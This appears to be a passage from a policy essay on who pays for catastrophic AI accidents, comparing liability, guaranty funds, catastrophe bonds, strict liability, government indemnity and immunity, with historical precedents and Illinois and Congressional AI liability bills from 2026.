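Friedman would make the other leading AI companies pay whatever damages the responsible company could not. State guaranty funds in America already work this way for insurance. When an insurer fails, other insurers cover its claims. Suppose the company with $50 billion had four competitors with $200 billion each. After the $1,000 billion accident, the competitors would lose all $800 billion, and victims would still be $150 billion short.

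The safety programme would be worth no more to the company itself than before, but it would be worth $1 billion a year to each competitor, because it would halve that competitor's 1 per cent chance of losing $200 billion. Competitors would have good reason to press the company to adopt the programme, or even to pay for it themselves, but they would first have to find out how careful the company was. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law so that competitors could cooperate. Nuclear reactor owners share losses in a similar way, and people still disagree about how well they police one another.

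Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each company is, but the suggested measures of risk are computing power, model size and revenue from AI. Like Trout's fee, these measures would reward a company for being smaller rather than more careful.

A company might take more risks if its competitors have to pay for the harm it causes. Friedman's main answer is that they would pay only after the company had run out of money, so it would have as much to lose as before. But Friedman also considers rescuing a company earlier if its collapse would set back important safety work. If competitors paid everything above $20 billion, the programme would be worth only $0.2 billion a year to the company, the same as with a free indemnity. Making the company repay its competitors over time would restore some of its incentive to reduce risk.

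Investors could instead take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which Reti and Weil propose in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them interest. If a specified disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damages. The interest rate would depend partly on an independent rating of the developer's safety.

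Investors want a large reward for a risk they understand poorly. Reti and Weil assume that the interest rate would equal the expected yearly loss plus four to six times that amount. If the multiple were five, a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing everything would mean 6 per cent interest, and halving the risk would reduce it to 3 per cent. If the company had $5 billion of these bonds outstanding, the programme would save it another $150 million a year.

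The difficulty is selling enough bonds. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers together could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds at first, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within some years. A developer with $100 million of bonds would save only $3 million a year by adopting the programme. An AI disaster would probably also make technology shares fall at the same time as investors lost money on the bonds. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares.

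The contract must also define what counts as a disaster. A court could take years to award damages, while a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of certain resources, might not match the harm done. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when the measurable event occurs and releasing it once a court confirms who is liable.

### The cost of strict liability

Insurance gives a developer little reason to be careful unless the developer would otherwise have to pay. Weil and Arnold argue that even if the law requires insurance, premiums will not reflect the harm developers cause unless developers owe damages for it. Victims may find it very hard to prove that an AI developer was negligent, so Trout and Weil both want strict liability as well.

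Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Many of them already have health insurance or other cover. If developers became liable for many more injuries, they would insure against losses that the victims' policies already covered and raise prices to pay for it. Even if strict liability prevented some accidents, this extra cost could exceed the benefit.

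That argument is strong for everyday injuries to a developer's customers. It is weaker for catastrophes, because most victims would be strangers who don't pay the developer's prices, and their own insurers might be unable to pay so many claims at once. A government could apply strict liability only to very large accidents and leave the rest to negligence law. That would avoid most of the duplicate insurance, but developers would have less reason to take everyday precautions that might also prevent a disaster.

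## Whether indemnifying AGI operators would weaken accountability

Opponents of an indemnity often say it would let the company escape accountability. They may mean that the company should have a reason to be careful (deterrence), that its victims should receive their damages (compensation), that the public should find out what went wrong (disclosure), or that somebody should answer for it (blame). A full indemnity mainly risks weakening deterrence and can secure compensation, while an immunity can prevent all four.

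### Deterrence, compensation, disclosure and blame

The Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado shows that victims can be compensated with little disclosure and without any individual taking the blame. The government owned the plant and had indemnified the companies that ran it. Federal agents raided it in 1989, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell, the contractor at the time, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. Prosecutors charged no individuals, and a court sealed the grand jury's records. Neighbours sued in 1990 but did not get a settlement until 2016, which the Energy Department paid with public money. The indemnity did not cause all of these problems, since grand juries work in secret anyway.

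The table compares what happens after an accident under each arrangement.

| | Liability alone | Full indemnity | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Limited by what the company can lose | Only the company's other motives remain | Only the company's other motives remain |
| Compensation | Until the company's money runs out | In full, if the government can pay | None |
| Disclosure | Lawsuits can force out records, unless the company settles | The same, but the company can settle with public money | No lawsuits to force out records |
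| Blame | A court can find the company at fault and make it pay | A court can find the company at fault, but taxpayers pay | No ruling on damages |

If operators were immune from lawsuits, prosecutors and official investigators could still act, but victims couldn't make them. Without that immunity, anyone with a claim could sue.

An indemnity pays victims only if the company owes them damages, which is doubtful for some of the harms people worry about most. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own. Weil warns in the same article that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, without anybody being legally liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that gaps in the law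 remain, especially for developers.

Governments can also pay victims without a lawsuit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up a compensation fund, and about 97 per cent of the families of those killed accepted its money and gave up their right to sue the airlines. The few lawsuits over deaths all settled before trial. The families received their money much sooner than Rocky Flats' neighbours did, but no jury decided whether the airlines' security had been negligent.

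### Three operators

The amount of deterrence an indemnity removes depends on the operator. Suppose a wealthy company, a smaller developer and a government contractor each have, as in the earlier example, a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1,000 billion of harm and a 4 per cent chance of causing $5 billion. A safety programme would halve both risks.

The wealthy company is worth $1,400 billion. As in the earlier illustration, the large accident would destroy $1,000 billion of that even if nobody sued, and lawsuits would take the other $400 billion. The smaller developer is worth $4 billion, half of it in cash. The large accident would destroy its business, and lawsuits would take the cash. The small accident would harm people who are not customers, so both companies would keep their customers, but the $5 billion in damages would ruin the smaller one. The contractor has $100 million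 in cash and expects another $250 million in fees, and the government would end its contract after either accident.

| Operator | What liability makes the programme worth per year | What other losses make it worth | Share of the incentive a full indemnity removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy company | $2.1 billion | $5 billion | About 30% |
| Smaller developer | $90 million | $10 million | 90% |
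| Contractor | $2.5 million | $6.25 million | About 30% |

For example, liability makes the programme worth $90 million a year to the smaller developer (0.005 × $2 billion + 0.02 × $4 billion).

With a full indemnity, the wealthy company would drop the programme only if it cost between $5 billion and $7.1 billion a year. Few precautions are likely to fall within that narrow range. But a precaution that helps only against the small accident would be worth nothing to the company, down from $100 million a year. For this company, an indemnity would mainly weaken the incentive to prevent accidents that are terrible for strangers but easily survivable for the business. Regulators, fines and prosecutors would have to replace the lost pressure. Eastland reports that President Trump wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of hand, and that the administration's AI task force has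 threatened unspecified consequences for companies that are slow to disclose incidents. It is hard to know how seriously a company should take such a threat.

The smaller developer would lose nearly all of its incentive, because a $5 billion lawsuit is what would most likely destroy it. Fines could not replace much of this incentive, because they too are limited to what the company owns. Regulators could still stop it from training or releasing a model, and prosecutors could still charge its managers. An indemnity might also bring more such companies into dangerous work. Business customers have some reason to prefer a supplier that could pay for its mistakes, and a government promise to pay would remove the smaller companies' disadvantage. In Texas, requiring small drillers to put up money drove many of the worst ones out of the industry, and a free indemnity could have the opposite effect.

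Fees matter more to the contractor than lawsuits do. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst in an underground store in New Mexico, closing the store for nearly three years. The Energy Department paid the laboratory's contractor about $6 million of a possible $63 million fee for that year and later gave the contract to a different group of organisations. The government could evidently still punish the contractor even though it had a nuclear indemnity throughout. But the University of California was a partner in both groups, and a government with only one AGI contractor might find that contractor much harder to replace.

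### When the government owns the project

When an ordinary company causes an accident, victims can sue it and a judge can order it to hand over its records. In a government AGI project, the government would own the model, supervise the contractor, pay the claims and decide which records were secret.

Someone harmed by the project might try suing the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue over federal employees' negligence, but generally not over contractors' mistakes or decisions that involve policy judgement. It also doesn't allow strict liability. In 1947, fertiliser made under a federal programme exploded in the port of Texas City and killed nearly 600 people. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the government was not liable, because the decisions behind the programme involved policy judgement. Victims had to wait for Congress to compensate them. A decision to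 skip a month of testing to stay ahead of China might well get the same protection.

Victims could sue the contractor instead, although the contractor might rely on the defence for those who follow the government's specifications. If the contractor had an indemnity and gave up that defence, the government would pay damages that nobody could have won from it directly. An indemnity may therefore do more for compensation and remove less deterrence in a government project than at a private company.

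The victims would still need evidence. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to show its accident report even to the judge, and in 1953 the Supreme Court allowed this because the report might contain military secrets. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment. Courts still apply that ruling, so the records of an AGI accident could stay secret even if they were mainly embarrassing.

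### What plans for an AGI project rely on

Plans for such a project rely mostly on internal controls. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safety features for a project directly controlled by the US government. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to refuse the training of a new model or wider permissions for an existing one. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and development could continue past a checkpoint only after someone had made a positive case that it was safe.

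The other features cover urgent reporting, planning for foreign threats, ways to verify international agreements, and limits on letting AI speed up the research. None of the seven features covers liability or indemnity.

These controls have a great advantage over liability because they operate before an accident. A board can refuse to train a model that might kill everyone, whereas nobody could sue after such a catastrophe. The controls may also deter carelessness if staff know that auditors will read their work. Hastings-Woodhouse would give worried employees a formal way to dissent, with a representative to keep them anonymous, and would protect whistleblowers who reasonably believed that speaking out made a catastrophe less likely. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which the United States uses to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time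 critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

But the warnings would go to the board, senior officials, the auditors and the risk team. All of them work for the project or the government that owns it, so the public might learn nothing. Someone would still have to decide how to compensate victims if the controls failed.

In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made the best-known call for such a project. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI and listed steps on contracts, funding and priority for supplies, but it did not say who would pay for an accident.

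A government might also force companies to take part. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act may allow the president to compel them to accept contracts, although people dispute how far this power goes. The Act also protects companies from damages for actions that result from obeying orders under it. During the Vietnam War, chemical companies had to supply the herbicide Agent Orange under the Act, and in 1984 its manufacturers settled veterans' claims for $180 million. Two of them sought reimbursement from the government, but the Supreme Court rejected their claims in 1996, holding among other things that the Act gave companies immunity, not indemnity. A company ordered to work on AGI might therefore have a defence against victims' claims, without any promise that someone else would compensate the victims.

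### The Illinois bills

American legislators have so far debated immunity and liability but hardly discussed indemnity. The clearest proposal for immunity is Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which Cutinello describes as an OpenAI initiative. It would protect the developer of an advanced model from liability for "critical harms". The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

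To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report summarising its tests. It could instead satisfy the publication conditions by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

The judgment-proof problem does not justify this immunity, because the protection starts at $1 billion, which the leading developers could pay many times over. Oddly, the threshold also means that a developer could owe $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of property damage, but nothing for one that did $1 billion.

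Offering immunity in return for safety can work in principle. Suppose both accidents in the example counted as critical harms, and the company with $50 billion would otherwise be liable for them. It would expect to lose $700 million a year (0.01 × $50 billion + 0.04 × $5 billion), so it would pay up to that much to qualify for immunity. Under ordinary liability, the safety programme is worth only $350 million a year to the company, so requiring the programme as a condition of immunity would double its incentive to adopt it. But under the bill, the developer writes its own protocol, needs to publish only a high-level summary, and can redact parts of that summary. The company could probably qualify for far less than $350 million, and the risk of damages would then give it no reason to buy the programme.

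In the dispute over Illinois bill SB3444, OpenAI said it supports better transparency and risk reduction, and hopes state laws will shape a national standard (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Law professor Anat Lior objected in the same article that the bill sets a very low bar, because intent is so hard to prove where AI is involved. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Even the bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping relief (PPC Land, 2026). The bill missed its deadline, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the legislature's record (*SB3444*, 2026).

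Anthropic preferred another Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also make them liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. It would help with disclosure, but its liability provision does not cover strangers, who would be most of the victims of an AI catastrophe.

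Illinois instead passed a third bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It requires the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to have a framework for reducing risks and to pay for an independent audit every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). Legislators amended the bill after requests from a state agency, the campaign group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The newspaper group CNHI reports that one amendment made clear that the law creates no civil liability, though it is not known who asked for it. The law therefore does not give OpenAI the immunity it wanted, and it creates no new right for victims to sue.

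### The proposals in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. The bill would make developers strictly liable for harm. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. That could fill the gap that Weil describes, but the smaller company above would remain judgment-proof.

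Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill in late September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes it as making developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties for hacking. That article describes the bill as forthcoming, but Graham (2026) writes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators have introduced it. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability. The White House took a gentler approach that week by having AI executives sign a list of safety commitments. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", so they are presumably not legally enforceable.

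Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. Most injury claims in America rest on state tort law, so the bill's effect on liability depends heavily on how broadly the senators word the override clause. If the clause blocked tort claims and the bill created no federal right to sue, developers would in effect have immunity, although the power to block a release would still protect the public. The senators had not published a text by mid-September.

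| Proposal | Effect on liability | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Conditional immunity for critical harms | Back in the assignments committee, 22 May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3261 | New liability for harm to children | Under consideration, April 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None; requires audits and reports | Law, signed 6 July 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Strict liability for developers | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |
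| Hawley–Murphy bill | Liability for reckless design and deployment | Announced September 2026; reports differ on whether they have introduced it |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Duty of care; could limit state claims | No text by mid-September 2026 |

None of these is an indemnity. Two proposals outside the table mark the ends of the debate. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model state law that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and bar them from arguing that the AI acted on its own. A federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum would instead not hold developers responsible when somebody else misused their tools. This partial immunity could cover some of the worst cases, such as a terrorist using a model to design a weapon.

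### The case for an indemnity and the case against

The case for an indemnity is strongest when the government wants dangerous work done and the companies able to do it would refuse. Officials might want a company to test whether a model can design a bioweapon, or to run a secure AGI project because they think a hostile country is about to finish its own. A company with $230 billion could reasonably decline to risk all of it on a government contract worth $1 billion a year. An indemnity would let the government hire the company anyway, which is the argument the Energy Department makes about its nuclear sites. Victims would also receive full compensation.

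It also seems fair for the government to pay if it owns the model and sets the timetable, because it then decides how much risk to accept. The Agent Orange manufacturers had a reasonable complaint when they had to pay claims over a product the government had ordered them to make.

Most of this does not apply to companies building AGI for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed more than $1.6 trillion to computing without any promise that the government will pay their damages. An indemnity would therefore transfer a cost they have already accepted to the public, without producing work that would otherwise go undone. The companies would have less reason to prevent accidents they could pay for and to avoid projects that were not worth their risks. A smaller developer might be unable to continue without an indemnity. But if its project is worth doing only when somebody else bears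 the losses, it is probably better for the project to stop, unless it brings the public large benefits that the company cannot charge for.

Another of Weil's objections applies to government projects too. When the American government agreed to bear part of the cost of a nuclear disaster, it also regulated reactors closely, and experts now broadly agree on what that regulation should require. There is no such agreement on regulating AI. According to PPC Land, Weil told Politico that covering AI's most extreme risks without similar regulation would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". A defender of indemnities could answer that liability does little to reduce those risks anyway. That is true for the contractor and for the risk of human extinction, but less true for a company that could pay tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

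Even where an indemnity is justified, government officials who approved a project, supervised it badly and then had to pay for the damage would have a strong reason to settle quietly. A separate investigator would help. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes regardless of who will pay for the damage, and the law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. A similar body with security clearances could investigate accidents at an AGI project, although the government might still classify its findings.
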